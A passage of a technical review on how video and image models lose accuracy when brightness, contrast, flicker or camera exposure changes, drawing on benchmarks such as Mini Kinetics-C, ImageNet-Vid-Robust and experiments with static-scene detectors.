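With A = 4, B = 4, D = 2 and N = 0, the variance is 0.5 for a clean picture and 0.25 at σ = 2. The class information is no weaker, but it makes up a smaller share of the total. The formula is proven for this idealised model, but the claim that CLIP encodes haze or greyness as such a shared pattern is an interpretation of the measurements.

The theory includes a form of layer normalisation, so rescaling the features does not prevent the collapse. The two-class model differs because contrast simply multiplies the detail by c and any variance from the detail by c². At c = 0.5, both the between-class and the within-class variance would fall to a quarter, and the classes would overlap no more than before. A model with new decision boundaries could still separate them, much as the networks that Pan and Zufelt retrained at half contrast did. CLIP,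 however, compares the altered pictures with unchanged written descriptions.

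## How much accuracy do video models lose when brightness or contrast is altered?

In the best-documented test on everyday action videos, lowering the contrast reduced video models' accuracy about three times as much as raising the brightness. Yi and colleagues tested eight models at five levels of severity. On average, reduced contrast lowered their accuracy by 19.5 to 28.7 percentage points, and increased brightness lowered it by 6.1 to 8.9. The test dates from 2021, and researchers have since moved on to other encoders.

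### Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C

Yi and colleagues made two test sets by corrupting existing videos. For Mini Kinetics-C they picked 200 of the 400 Kinetics classes at random, and for Mini SSV2-C they picked 87 of the 174 classes in Something-Something v2. They applied all 60 combinations of corruption and severity to every validation video in those classes. Half of the Kinetics validation set is about 10,000 videos, so Mini Kinetics-C contains roughly 600,000.

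Six of the corruptions depend only on a single frame: contrast, brightness, saturation, fog, rain and shot noise (grain caused by the random arrival of light). The other six involve consecutive frames: motion blur, two kinds of video compression, bit errors, lost packets and a changed frame rate. To better match what real video systems encounter, Yi and colleagues included fewer types of noise and blur than the usual still-image benchmarks, and more weather and transmission faults.

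Every model in the main comparison was trained only on clean videos, on the assumption that nobody knows in advance what will go wrong with a camera's footage. In separate experiments, adding noise or corruption to the training videos did not help. Each model received 32 frames from a video and gave one label.

The scoring has three steps. If A(k, j) is a model's accuracy under corruption k at severity j, its performance under that corruption is the average over the five severities:

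PC(k) = [A(k, 1) + A(k, 2) + … + A(k, 5)] ÷ 5

Mean performance under corruption, mPC, averages this over all 12 types:

mPC = [PC(1) + PC(2) + … + PC(12)] ÷ 12

Relative performance, rPC, divides the result by the accuracy on clean videos:

rPC = mPC ÷ clean accuracy

I3D's accuracy falls from 70.5% on clean video to an average of 57.7% on corrupted video (mPC), so it keeps 81.8% of its clean accuracy (rPC). It keeps 98% when the frame rate changes but only 66% when contrast is reduced. The overall score is therefore a poor guide when low contrast is the main problem.

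Averaging over severity levels also hides how accuracy changes as the alteration gets stronger. I3D averages 46.3% under reduced contrast. That average could come from accuracies of 66, 62, 54, 38 and 11.5% at the five levels, or from 54, 50, 46, 43 and 38.5% (both sequences are invented for illustration). If a camera's footage only ever reached the mildest level, the model would lose 4.5 points in the first case and 16.5 in the second. Dodge and colleagues found that accuracy on still images fell only once contrast was greatly reduced, which makes a late, steep fall more likely.

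### The losses on Mini Kinetics-C

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities, and losses in percentage points. S3D is a version of I3D that uses less computation by replacing many of the 3D convolutions with 2D ones. The two 3D ResNets, with 18 and 50 layers, extend a standard image network across time. TAM is an efficient network that combines information across frames.

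| Model | Clean | Reduced contrast | Loss | Increased brightness | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3D | 69.4 | 46.4 | 23.0 | 62.0 | 7.4 |
| I3D | 70.5 | 46.3 | 24.2 | 63.1 | 7.4 |
| 3D ResNet-18 | 66.2 | 43.0 | 23.2 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 73.0 | 51.5 | 21.5 | 65.8 | 7.2 |
| SlowFast | 69.2 | 46.5 | 22.7 | 61.2 | 8.0 |
| X3D-M | 62.6 | 40.9 | 21.7 | 54.8 | 7.8 |
| TAM | 66.9 | 38.2 | 28.7 | 58.0 | 8.9 |
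| TimeSformer | 82.2 | 62.7 | 19.5 | 76.1 | 6.1 |

With about 10,000 videos, chance can shift a model's measured accuracy by roughly one point in either direction. The small differences between S3D, I3D and 3D ResNet-18 could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between the contrast and brightness columns is far too large for that.

Changes in contrast reduced accuracy by similar amounts in all eight models, whereas shot noise reduced it by 7.5 points in TimeSformer and 35.8 in SlowFast. Changes in saturation reduced accuracy by 12.6 to 21.6 points, between the losses for brightness and contrast. Synthetic fog, which also lowers contrast, reduced it by 21.8 to 31.1 points.

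### Is contrast really the more harmful change?

The table compares settings chosen by Yi and colleagues, who used contrast factors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and raised brightness by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They kept the videos recognisable to people even at the highest severity. The mildest contrast setting halves the contrast, while the mildest brightness setting raises brightness by about 25 on a scale from 0 to 255.

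Their software describes each pixel by hue, saturation and "value", which is the largest of its red, green and blue numbers, and brightens the picture by raising only the value. For a grey pixel this is the same as adding the offset b defined earlier, but for a coloured pixel it multiplies all three numbers by the same factor. For example, raising the value by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale changes a pixel of 60, 120 and 180 to 68.5, 137 and 205.5, so blue gains 25.5 and red only 8.5. All five levels brighten the picture, so the brightness column provides no evidence about underexposed video.

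Nothing makes level 3 of one corruption equal to level 3 of another. The grey frame with values 60, 120 and 180 shows how much depends on the measure chosen:

| Change | New pixel values | Average change per pixel | Gap between darkest and brightest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60, 120, 180 | 0 | 120 |
| Contrast, level 1 (c = 0.5) | 90, 120, 150 | 20 | 60 |
| Brightness, level 1 (+0.1) | 85.5, 145.5, 205.5 | 25.5 | 120 |
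| Contrast, level 5 (c = 0.1) | 114, 120, 126 | 36 | 12 |
| Brightness, level 5 (+0.5) | 187.5, 247.5, 255 | 110 | 67.5 |

Whether contrast looks like the more harmful change depends on which of two reasonable measures is used to compare the sizes of the changes. The brightness change is larger at both levels when measured by the average change per pixel, yet it reduces accuracy less, which makes contrast look more harmful. If the gap between pixels is used instead, the contrast change is larger at both levels, so its greater effect on accuracy is unsurprising.

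Other benchmarks use different settings under the same names. The practice comes from ImageNet-C, a set of 75 corruptions for still images introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). The software library yamle contains an adapted copy of its code, in which the brightness levels for ordinary photographs match those of Yi and colleagues, but the contrast factors run from 0.4 down to 0.05. For pictures 32 pixels or less across, the contrast factors run from 0.75 to 0.15. Level 3 contrast therefore means c = 0.4 for these small pictures, c = 0.2 for a photograph and c = 0.3 for a video in Mini Kinetics-C. The lowest two saturation levels reduce the colour, while the other three intensify it.

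The unfiltered ImageNet network that Yin and colleagues tested lost 6.4 points of accuracy to brightness changes, much like the video models, but 31.7 points to contrast changes. Its contrast loss was therefore about five times its brightness loss, compared with about three times on Mini Kinetics-C. The harsher contrast factors in the ImageNet test probably explain part of that difference.

Researchers have tried to put corruptions on a common scale. Kamann (2020), in *Benchmarking the Robustness*, gives signal-to-noise ratios for image corruptions, but only for types of noise. Bastola, Luitel and colleagues (2026), in *RobustFormer*, calculated the peak signal-to-noise ratio of several video corruptions. This ratio is based on the squared differences between the original and altered pixels, and a higher value means a closer match. At level 1 it was 29.1 decibels for rain and 9.9 for shot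 noise, so the same level stood for very different amounts of damage. The ratio for shot noise also rose to 21.2 decibels at level 5, so the supposedly strongest level altered the frames least.

It would be more useful to match photometric changes by how much they impair human recognition, or by how often each occurs in real footage, than by signal-to-noise ratio. By that ratio, a uniform brightening counts as heavy damage even when every edge survives. He and colleagues similarly warn that their own synthetic corruptions do not yield a general ranking of difficulty, because the settings are fixed and the source videos differ.

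Changing contrast therefore reduces accuracy more than changing brightness at the levels Yi and colleagues chose, but their results do not establish that this is true in general.

### Why does Something-Something v2 lose less to contrast?

Reducing contrast lowered the accuracy of six convolutional networks by 9.6 to 13.8 points on Mini SSV2-C, about half the drop on Mini Kinetics-C with the same settings.

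| Model | Clean | Reduced contrast | Loss | Increased brightness | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3D | 58.2 | 48.1 | 10.1 | 52.3 | 5.9 |
| I3D | 58.5 | 46.3 | 12.2 | 53.1 | 5.4 |
| 3D ResNet-18 | 53.0 | 42.9 | 10.1 | 48.0 | 5.0 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 57.4 | 47.8 | 9.6 | 51.5 | 5.9 |
| SlowFast | 48.7 | 34.9 | 13.8 | 40.4 | 8.3 |
| X3D-M | 49.9 | 39.4 | 10.5 | 44.2 | 5.7 |

The models lose less accuracy on Mini SSV2-C than on Mini Kinetics-C, partly because their clean accuracy is lower to begin with. But the loss is also smaller as a share of clean accuracy. With altered contrast, I3D lost 34% of its clean accuracy on Mini Kinetics-C and 21% on Mini SSV2-C.

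Yi and colleagues note that Something-Something v2 depends more on movement and contains less background than Kinetics. This suggests the hypothesis that low contrast removes the textures and faint background details that identify a setting but leaves the moving edges of a hand and an object visible.

Some of the study's other results also indicate that the models rely more on movement in Mini SSV2-C than in Mini Kinetics-C. Changing the frame rate disturbs movement but leaves the look of each frame alone, and it lowered the six networks' accuracy by 9.5 to 11.6 points on Mini SSV2-C, compared with 0.7 to 1.6 on Mini Kinetics-C. Motion blur also did more harm on Mini SSV2-C, while fog, which mostly affects appearance, did less.

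The brightness results don't fit well with the idea that relying on movement protects the models. Lower contrast also weakens the evidence from movement, whereas a constant brightness offset leaves it intact unless pixels clip, so relying on movement should protect against brightness changes at least as well as against contrast changes. But I3D's losses to brightness were almost the same on both datasets, at 10% of its clean accuracy on Mini Kinetics-C and 9% on Mini SSV2-C. Clipping may account for some of this, since the strongest brightness level pushes every pixel above the middle of the scale to the maximum.

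The footage could also be responsible. Something-Something v2 mostly shows people handling everyday objects, often close to the camera, and a large object against a plain background may have strong edges whether or not it moves. In the two-class model, the detail term s would then be large, and the label would stay correct until c was very small. The dataset also has 87 classes, compared with 200 in the other, so fewer wrong labels could overtake the correct one. Researchers could separate these explanations by using the same videos throughout, for example by comparing how much accuracy falls when contrast is reduced on intact clips and on the same clips with the movement removed.

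### Does the transformer's lead come from its design?

TimeSformer had the highest clean accuracy on Mini Kinetics-C and lost the least accuracy when contrast or brightness was altered. Yi and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more robust to corruption than the convolutional networks. However, TimeSformer also differs from them in size and may differ in pretraining.

TimeSformer's lead might be due to its size, since Yi and colleagues report that robustness rises with a model's capacity and computing cost. *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models* (Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues, 2023) lists 122 million parameters for TimeSformer, 28 million for I3D and 3.8 million for its version of X3D.

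Adding layers to a 3D ResNet only slightly reduced the accuracy it lost when contrast was altered. Going from 18 to 50 layers cut the loss from 23.2 to 21.5 points on Mini Kinetics-C and from 10.1 to 9.6 points on Mini SSV2-C. The loss from altered brightness hardly changed. TAM, which uses a 50-layer ResNet, lost more accuracy to altered contrast than the 18-layer 3D ResNet did, so other design choices can outweigh depth.

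Schiappa and colleagues offer a closer match in size. They tested six models on Kinetics-400 under 90 perturbations and calculated the share of clean accuracy that each model kept:

| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MViT | Transformer | 36.6 | 91% |
| TimeSformer | Transformer | 122 | 88% |
| R3D | Convolutional | 32.5 | 80% |
| I3D | Convolutional | 28.0 | 80% |
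| X3D | Convolutional | 3.8 | 80% |
| SlowFast | Convolutional | 34.6 | 78% |

Model size seems to explain little of the transformers' lead. MViT is about as large as SlowFast but kept 13 percentage points more of its accuracy. MViT also did better than TimeSformer, which has more than three times as many parameters. X3D, a very small model, did as well as I3D. Schiappa and colleagues conclude that more capacity does not necessarily make a model more robust, which they note contradicts Yi and colleagues.

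But these 90 perturbations consist of noise, blur, compression, disturbed frame order and camera movement, and include no brightness or contrast changes. TimeSformer's advantage in the earlier test came largely from noise. Under shot noise, it kept 91% of its clean accuracy, while 3D ResNet-50 kept 68%. Under reduced contrast, they kept 76% and 71%, and under fog both kept 67%. The evidence for a transformer advantage is therefore much weaker for brightness and contrast changes than for corruption in general.

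Pretraining is harder to rule out as an explanation for differences in robustness between designs. Schiappa and colleagues trained models on two smaller action datasets, UCF101 and HMDB51, either from scratch or from weights already trained on Kinetics-400. Pretraining made the models more robust, especially the transformers. If a pretrained transformer is more robust than a pretrained convolutional network, part of the difference may therefore come from the pretraining data rather than the design. Several of the convolutional networks that Yi and colleagues tested also started from weights trained on ImageNet, so their experiment was not a simple comparison of models with and without pretraining.

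TimeSformer's lead over convolutional networks also depends on the dataset. Its relative performance under all 12 corruptions was 86.9% on Mini Kinetics-C, nearly five points above the best convolutional network. On Mini SSV2-C it was about 82.1%, against 81.8% for S3D. In the tests by Schiappa and colleagues on Something-Something v2, TimeSformer kept 77% of its accuracy and X3D kept 76%. Video transformers often start from weights trained on still images, which would help most where appearance decides the label. This explanation fits the results, but neither study isolates the effect of pretraining. Isolating it would require testing a transformer and a convolutional network of equal size, with the same pretraining, at each contrast level.

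### Tests of recent video encoders

No published test appears to have measured how much accuracy VideoMAEv2, InternVideo2 or V-JEPA 2, three recent and widely used video encoders, lose when contrast is reduced. The only direct comparison for brightness leaves out InternVideo2.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) compared four encoders that had learned mainly from unlabelled video. VideoMAEv2 learns by reconstructing the pixels in hidden parts of a video. V-JEPA 2 and its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, instead predict a network's internal description of the hidden parts. VideoPrism combines masked prediction with matching videos to text. The researchers used versions of the same size, kept the encoders fixed and trained an identical small classifier on top of each. They tested 500 videos from Something-Something v2 under six corruptions, including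 brightness, at three severities.

V-JEPA 2.1 had the highest accuracy at every severity and lost accuracy most slowly, with V-JEPA 2 close behind. VideoMAEv2 and VideoPrism lost accuracy faster. Brightness was among the corruptions where V-JEPA 2.1 led by the most. The four encoders ranked in the same order on a second dataset, which shows kitchen activities filmed from the camera wearer's point of view.

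Alrasheed and colleagues attribute the difference to what the encoders learn to predict. An encoder that reconstructs pixels has to represent the exact lighting, because a wrong brightness counts as an error. One that predicts an internal description can represent a bright and a dark version of the same scene almost identically. This explanation is plausible, but the encoders also differ in their training data and other details of their release. The amount of data seems less likely to be the cause, because the original V-JEPA closely matched V-JEPA 2 after pretraining on about a tenth as much.

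The test used 500 videos, which limits finer comparisons. A single accuracy can be off by about four percentage points in either direction by chance, which is more than half the drop that brightness changes caused for most models on Mini SSV2-C.

The same experiment is evidence against transformers being inherently robust. All four encoders are transformers of equal size, yet they differ clearly in robustness. Alrasheed and colleagues also tested a TimeSformer trained with labels for this task, whose accuracy was competitive on clean videos but not on corrupted ones.

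Even at the highest severity, VideoPrism's features for a corrupted video stayed almost identical to its features for the clean one, but it kept the smallest share of its accuracy of the encoders tested. V-JEPA's features changed more but remained more useful. Features that barely change can still lose the small differences that separate one action from another, so high similarity between clean and corrupted features is not evidence that a model's predictions will stay the same.

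In another recent test, Bastola and colleagues ran VideoMAE, the predecessor of VideoMAEv2, on the UCF101 version of the benchmark by Schiappa and colleagues, which contains no brightness or contrast changes. VideoMAE lost about 3 points to blur and 11 to noise, while TimeSformer lost 16 and 24.

*CAM-VFD* (2026) tests brightness and contrast changes on a system that detects AI-generated video partly from VideoMAE's features. On unaltered videos, the system's accuracy was 99.7% on the easier of two test sets and 90.2% on the harder one. It stayed above 86% on both with brightness offsets of up to 0.1 and contrast factors between 0.7 and 1.3. The mildest contrast change in Mini Kinetics-C, a factor of 0.5, is more severe than any of these contrast changes. The detector also uses two image models, so its stability cannot be credited to VideoMAE alone.

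## Do small lighting and exposure changes between ordinary frames alter decisions?

Image models often change their answers between neighbouring video frames that look the same to a person. In one experiment where nothing in the scene moved, flickering mains lighting and the camera's automatic settings appeared to cause some of these changes. Larger studies of everyday video show how common the problem is, but they cannot separate the effects of lighting from those of movement. All of this evidence comes from models that process one frame at a time.

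### Neighbouring frames in YouTube videos

In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on single video frames and tested them on the frames just before and after. The frames came from YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a collection of 380,000 unedited video segments that each feature a labelled object. The researchers picked 56,209 "anchor" frames in 23 classes and took five earlier and five later frames for each at 15 frames per second, so every neighbour is between a fifteenth and a third of a second from its anchor.

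The study used 24 models, made by training each of 12 network designs once from scratch and once starting from ImageNet weights. The models trained from scratch labelled 72.5% to 80.4% of test frames correctly, and the others 83.9% to 88.7%. Training left out colour changes, because including them would have made the models unusually robust to those changes.

Gu and colleagues define robustness as accuracy on the second picture, counting only the cases where the model got the first one right:

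R = P( f(d(x)) = y | f(x) = y )

Here x is the anchor frame, y is its label, f is the model, and d(x) is either a neighbouring frame or a distorted copy of the anchor. If a model labels 700 of 1,000 anchors correctly and also labels a neighbouring frame correctly for 630 of those 700, R is 90%. Comparing accuracy on the two sets of frames would miss most of these errors, because neighbouring frames are about as hard to label as the anchors, so wrong answers become right about as often as right answers become wrong.

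Robustness fell as the frames got further apart in time, and more accurate models were more robust. The researchers then tested the same models on ten synthetic distortions and calculated how closely robustness to each one tracked robustness to neighbouring frames across the 24 models:

| Synthetic change | Correlation with robustness to neighbouring frames |
|---|---|
| Small shift of the picture | 0.97 |
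| Saturation | 0.96 |
| Hue | 0.95 |
| Brightness | 0.93 |
| Contrast | 0.77 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 |
| Pixelation | −0.10 |

Gu and colleagues recommend small shifts and colour changes as substitutes when no suitable video is available for testing.

### Do brightness changes cause these errors?

The correlation of 0.93 does not show that brightness changes cause the errors between frames. It compares models, not pairs of frames, so it doesn't measure what changed from one frame to the next. Small shifts of the picture have an even higher correlation though they don't change the lighting, so the same reasoning would make movement the cause.

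A model's general accuracy could produce both correlations. A more accurate model tends to do better on brightened pictures, on shifted pictures and on neighbouring frames, even if the three have nothing else in common. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, make this objection to the earlier study. They tested 204 ImageNet models and measured what they call effective robustness:

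effective robustness = accuracy on the changed pictures − accuracy expected from the model's score on the unchanged ones

The expected accuracy comes from a line fitted to the scores of ordinary models. For example, if ordinary models that score 80% on anchor frames usually score 65% on the changed frames, a model that scores 80% on anchor frames and 68% on the changed frames has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

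With general accuracy removed in this way, the correlation between robustness to brightness and robustness to neighbouring frames was only 0.15 to 0.29, depending on the video dataset and the version of the brightness test. For contrast, it was −0.50 to −0.61. Models trained on adversarial pictures may explain the negative figures. They did better than expected on neighbouring frames, by 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on the other. If they also did worse than expected at low contrast, the correlation would become negative.

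Taori and colleagues also describe a more direct test, on a model trained with altered saturation. Changing the saturation lowered this model's accuracy by only 1 point, compared with 12 for an ordinary model. But between video frames, its accuracy fell by 18 points and the ordinary model's by 19. Making a model robust to saturation therefore barely improved its stability between frames, despite the correlation of 0.96. The two studies also prepared their video frames differently, which may explain part of the gap between their correlations.

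### How much do neighbouring frames differ?

Gu and colleagues checked whether differences between nearby frames fall within a common limit for adversarial perturbations, which allows each pixel value to change by at most 16 levels out of 255. In 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest pixel change in each pair averaged 213 levels. Only 1.6% of all pairs were within the limit. Among pairs where the model got the anchor frame right and its neighbour wrong, the share was below 0.01%.

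Movement is the likely reason, because a dark edge that shifts by one pixel across a bright wall can change a pixel by more than 100 levels. One such pixel is enough to put the pair outside the limit. Brightening the whole frame by 10 levels changes every pixel but stays within the limit.

The measure therefore does not capture how many pixels changed or whether they changed together, which distinguishes a change of light from a moving edge. A small, uniform change in brightness between two frames can be within the limit on its own, but any movement in the scene hides it.

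The two percentages also suggest that very similar frames rarely cause errors. If failing pairs were as likely as other pairs to be within the limit, 1.6% of them would be, but the actual share is less than a hundredth of that. However, pairs within the limit must contain almost no movement, so they are not typical video. Small changes can still cause errors if someone chooses them to mislead the model.

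### The worst of twenty similar frames

Some neighbouring frames look quite different, for example because the camera swings or someone walks in front of the object. For *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2021), Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues therefore had four trained reviewers compare each anchor frame with up to 20 neighbours, within about 0.3 seconds on either side. The reviewers rejected pairs with significant movement, a changed background or a change in blur, as well as pairs in which a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame.

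About 81% of the pairs passed. The two resulting test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, contain 3,139 anchors in total. YTBB-Robust shares some anchors with the earlier study. The reviewers added missing labels to 41% of the anchors in YTBB-Robust, so the earlier study may have counted some correct answers as errors.

Shankar and colleagues count a model as right on a set of similar frames only if it labels every frame in the set correctly. Across 47 classifiers, the median drop from accuracy on each set's anchor frame alone was 16 percentage points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 on YTBB-Robust. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the models.

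| Model | Test set | Anchor frame | Worst similar frame | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 67.5 | 52.5 | 15.0 |
| | YTBB-Robust | 57.0 | 43.8 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-152, further trained on video frames | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 84.8 | 70.2 | 14.6 |
| | YTBB-Robust | 92.9 | 84.7 | 8.2 |
| CLIP | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.3 | 89.2 | 6.1 |
| | YTBB-Robust | 95.2 | 88.5 | 6.7 |

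CLIP, which learned from 400 million pictures paired with text, was the most accurate and the most stable. But in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models of this kind from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common edits, including brightness and contrast changes, and found them generally not robust.

Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it, were unstable too. Three detectors lost 12.5 to 15.7 points of average precision, a score that reflects both missed objects and false detections. When Shankar and colleagues ignored the labels and scored only box position, the loss was still 10.6 to 12.4 points.

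These losses are larger than those in the earlier study mainly because the measure is stricter. Suppose a model is right on an anchor and has a 1% chance of error on each of 20 neighbours, so its accuracy on a randomly chosen neighbour is 99%. If the errors were independent, its chance of getting all 20 right would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. In real video, errors tend to fall on the same stretch of frames, so that chance would be between 82% and 99%. The stricter measure suits a system that acts on every frame, but it overstates how often a typical frame fails.

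The human review reduced the losses only slightly. Without it, the ResNet-152 models in the table would have lost 16.2 and 10.0 points instead of 14.6 and 8.2. Most of the instability therefore occurs between frames that people judge to be similar.

Lighting may still differ between these frames because the reviewers were not specifically told to reject lighting changes. But the frames also contain small movements, so the losses cannot be attributed to lighting. Training models on one synthetic corruption, such as noise, blur or altered contrast, did not make them more stable. Their median losses were 15.6 and 16.6 points on the two test sets.

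### A scene in which nothing moves

In *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022) observed that detectors' counts of cars and people rose and fell in recordings of nearly static streets, although the true number barely changed. To find the cause, they eliminated movement by pointing security cameras at a fixed arrangement of 3D models of people and cars under a fluorescent lamp. They then ran YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on each frame.

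Their measure, F2, is the change in the number of correct detections from one frame to the next, as a share of the objects present:

F2 = |correct detections in frame i − correct detections in frame i + 1| ÷ average number of objects in the two frames

F10 is the gap between the highest and lowest counts in ten consecutive frames, again as a share of the objects present. The researchers then took frames directly from the camera to remove video compression as a possible cause, and next lit the scene with a flicker-free lamp to remove flicker. The table gives the largest values they recorded.

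| Condition | Largest F2 | Largest F10 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed video, fluorescent lamp | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| No compression, fluorescent lamp | 13.0% | 17.4% |
| No compression, flicker-free lamp | 8.7% | 13.0% |

Removing flicker therefore cut the largest two-frame variation from 13.0% to 8.7%. The F2 values match whole numbers of objects if the scene contained 23. In that case, removing compression reduced the largest change between two frames from four objects to three, and then removing flicker reduced it to two.

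Each of these figures depends on the single worst pair of frames, so chance could affect it a lot. Paul and colleagues also ran statistical tests and found that removing compression and removing flicker each changed the detection counts. But these tests compare YOLOv5's average counts, so they can't show that its counts varied less. The new lamp may also have changed the amount or direction of the light, which could help a detector even if flicker did no harm.

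The instability also occurred with other detectors and cameras. With no movement, compression or flicker, the largest F2 was 13.0% for EfficientDet, another object detector, and ranged from 4.3% to 21.7% across three face detectors. With YOLOv5, it was 13.1% and 4.4% on two other cameras.

### How mains lighting flickers on camera

Lamps on 50 or 60 Hz mains power can brighten and dim 100 or 120 times a second, too fast for most people to notice. A camera can record the flicker because its exposures are short. An exposure of 1/1000 of a second may catch the lamp near its brightest or its dimmest. An exposure that lasts a whole number of flicker cycles, such as 1/60 of a second under 120 Hz flicker, collects the same amount of light whenever it starts, but it blurs moving objects.

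Most consumer cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the sensor one after another. Short exposures therefore catch the lamp at a different brightness in each row, which leaves dark bands across the picture. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BurstDeflicker*, describe the light that a fluorescent lamp gives each row as

L(y) = A × |cos(2πf·y/r + φ)|

Here y is the row number, f the mains frequency, r the number of rows the camera reads per second, A the lamp's peak strength and φ the point in the cycle when the frame starts. At 60 Hz and 100,000 rows per second, one cycle of light and dark spans about 833 rows. A picture with 512 rows covers about three-fifths of a cycle, so one part of it may be much darker than the rest.

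Steady light from other sources weakens the bands. If the steady light is k times as strong as the flickering light, a row exposed at the moment when the lamp gives no light has this share of its normal brightness:

k ÷ (k + 1)

The row is half as bright as normal when the two sources are equally strong, and three-quarters as bright when the steady light is three times as strong as the other.

Instance normalisation can cancel a uniform change, but it would leave the bands in place because it uses the same mean and standard deviation for every row.

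The bands may also move. When a camera records 30 frames per second, lights on 60 Hz mains go through exactly four flicker cycles in each frame interval, so the bands stay still. Lights on 50 Hz mains go through three and a third cycles, so the pattern shifts by a third of a cycle with every frame and repeats every three frames. The rows of a motionless scene then get brighter and darker ten times a second.

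LED lamps have reduced flicker but haven't eliminated it. *elaTCSF* (2025), a study of how people perceive flicker, notes that LEDs can still flicker with some driver circuits, at low brightness, or while being dimmed.

Qu and colleagues collected 4,000 flickering photographs from 369 real scenes and trained networks to remove the bands. One network's peak signal-to-noise ratio rose from 27.3 decibels with one frame to 30.3 with two, because an area that is dark in one frame may be well lit in the next. The researchers measured picture quality but not the effect on detection, so the test with the fluorescent lamp is more direct evidence that mains flicker changes a model's decisions.

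### Automatic exposure and gain

YOLOv5's count still varied by up to 8.7% without movement, compression or flicker. Paul and colleagues suggest that the camera's automatic adjustments to exposure time and gain cause the remaining variation. Gain amplifies the sensor's signal, which brightens the picture but also increases noise. *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk* (2025) explains that automatic exposure targets an average pixel value of about half the maximum. This produces a pleasant picture, but not necessarily the best one for recognition.

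A very small adjustment could change a count, because a detector reports an object only if its confidence is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, an object that scores 0.51 in one frame and 0.49 in the next disappears from the output.

Users of these security cameras can set upper limits on exposure time and gain, but the camera chooses the values for each frame within those limits. Paul and colleagues tested their hypothesis by changing the limit on exposure time, again without movement, compression or flicker. The largest F2 was 13.0% with a limit of 1/4 of a second and 8.7% with a limit of 1/120 of a second. The researchers also report 65.7% fewer mistakes in tracking objects from frame to frame with the shorter limit. The F2 values are the same as in the lamp experiment, probably because F2 changes in steps of one object.

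They attribute this to the lower limit leaving the camera fewer exposure times to choose from, which makes consecutive frames more alike. But the limit can also change the typical exposure time, which affects the brightness and noise of every frame. The researchers did not have the camera's settings for each frame, so they could not check whether the count changed when the exposure did. They describe the test as only a partial confirmation. Sensor noise would also make frames differ at a fixed exposure, so the clearest test would compare automatic settings with locked ones.

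A study with still cameras provides stronger evidence that exposure settings alone can change a model's answer, though its exposure changes were much larger than those between ordinary video frames. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) photographed 20 printed ImageNet pictures at five light levels, using automatic exposure and 27 manual settings. The table gives the average accuracy (%) of 12 image classifiers for small prints and for larger prints photographed with more zoom.

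| Exposure setting | Small prints | Large prints, zoomed in |
|---|---|---|
| Random manual setting | 31.2 | 58.9 |
| Automatic | 53.9 | 87.6 |
| Best single manual setting | 55.2 | 87.3 |
| Best manual setting for each picture and model | 79.2 | 95.8 |

Each comparison used the same picture and light, so differences between the rows come from the camera settings. The last row is an upper bound because the researchers chose those settings after seeing which ones gave the right answer. The settings were far apart, with each sensor sensitivity (ISO) value eight times the previous one. A camera filming a steady scene would normally make much smaller adjustments.

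How well automatic exposure worked also depended on how the researchers photographed the pictures. On an earlier set of photographs of the same 20 pictures, it reached only 28.4% accuracy, while a method that chooses the exposure using the model's confidence reached 49.0%. In all four of the new setups, automatic exposure did slightly better than that method.

### Retraining the detector on video frames

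Paul and colleagues reduced the instability by retraining YOLOv5, which had learned from still photographs, on 34,000 consecutive video frames. The frames came from cameras at sites such as airports, shopping centres and road junctions, in different weather and at different times of day. They changed only the final part of the network, which makes the detections, and training took under 90 minutes on one graphics card.

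On the static scene, the retrained model found 2.3 more objects per frame on average, a 14.3% improvement. On a street recording, the largest F2 fell from 42.1% to 32.5% after retraining, and the largest F10 fell from 47.4% to 33.2%.

The steadier detections also improved tracking. A tracker gives each object an ID and keeps it while the detector continues to find the object. If the detector loses the object and finds it again, the tracker assigns a new ID. On the street recording, which contained 29 real tracks, the tracker assigned 157 IDs with the original model and 94 with the retrained one. Paul and colleagues describe this as about 40% fewer tracking mistakes. The number of IDs in excess of the 29 real tracks fell by about half, from 128 to 65.

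The improvement is useful, but it does not confirm that exposure was the cause, because the new training frames also contained more suitable viewpoints, weather and vehicles than the original photographs. Training another copy of the model on the same number of unrelated frames from the same sites would have helped show whether consecutive frames, with their small changes in exposure, made the difference.

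Gu and colleagues found that no standard training technique made all 12 network designs more robust. The best results were gains in robustness of about one percentage point for particular designs.

### Unstable detections in recent systems

Newer detectors also lose objects from one frame to the next. *ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) studied three recent detectors on 200 dashcam clips labelled at five frames per second. It calls brief misses of a still-visible object "detector flicker" and lists lighting changes as one possible cause, along with partial obstruction, motion blur and changes in size.

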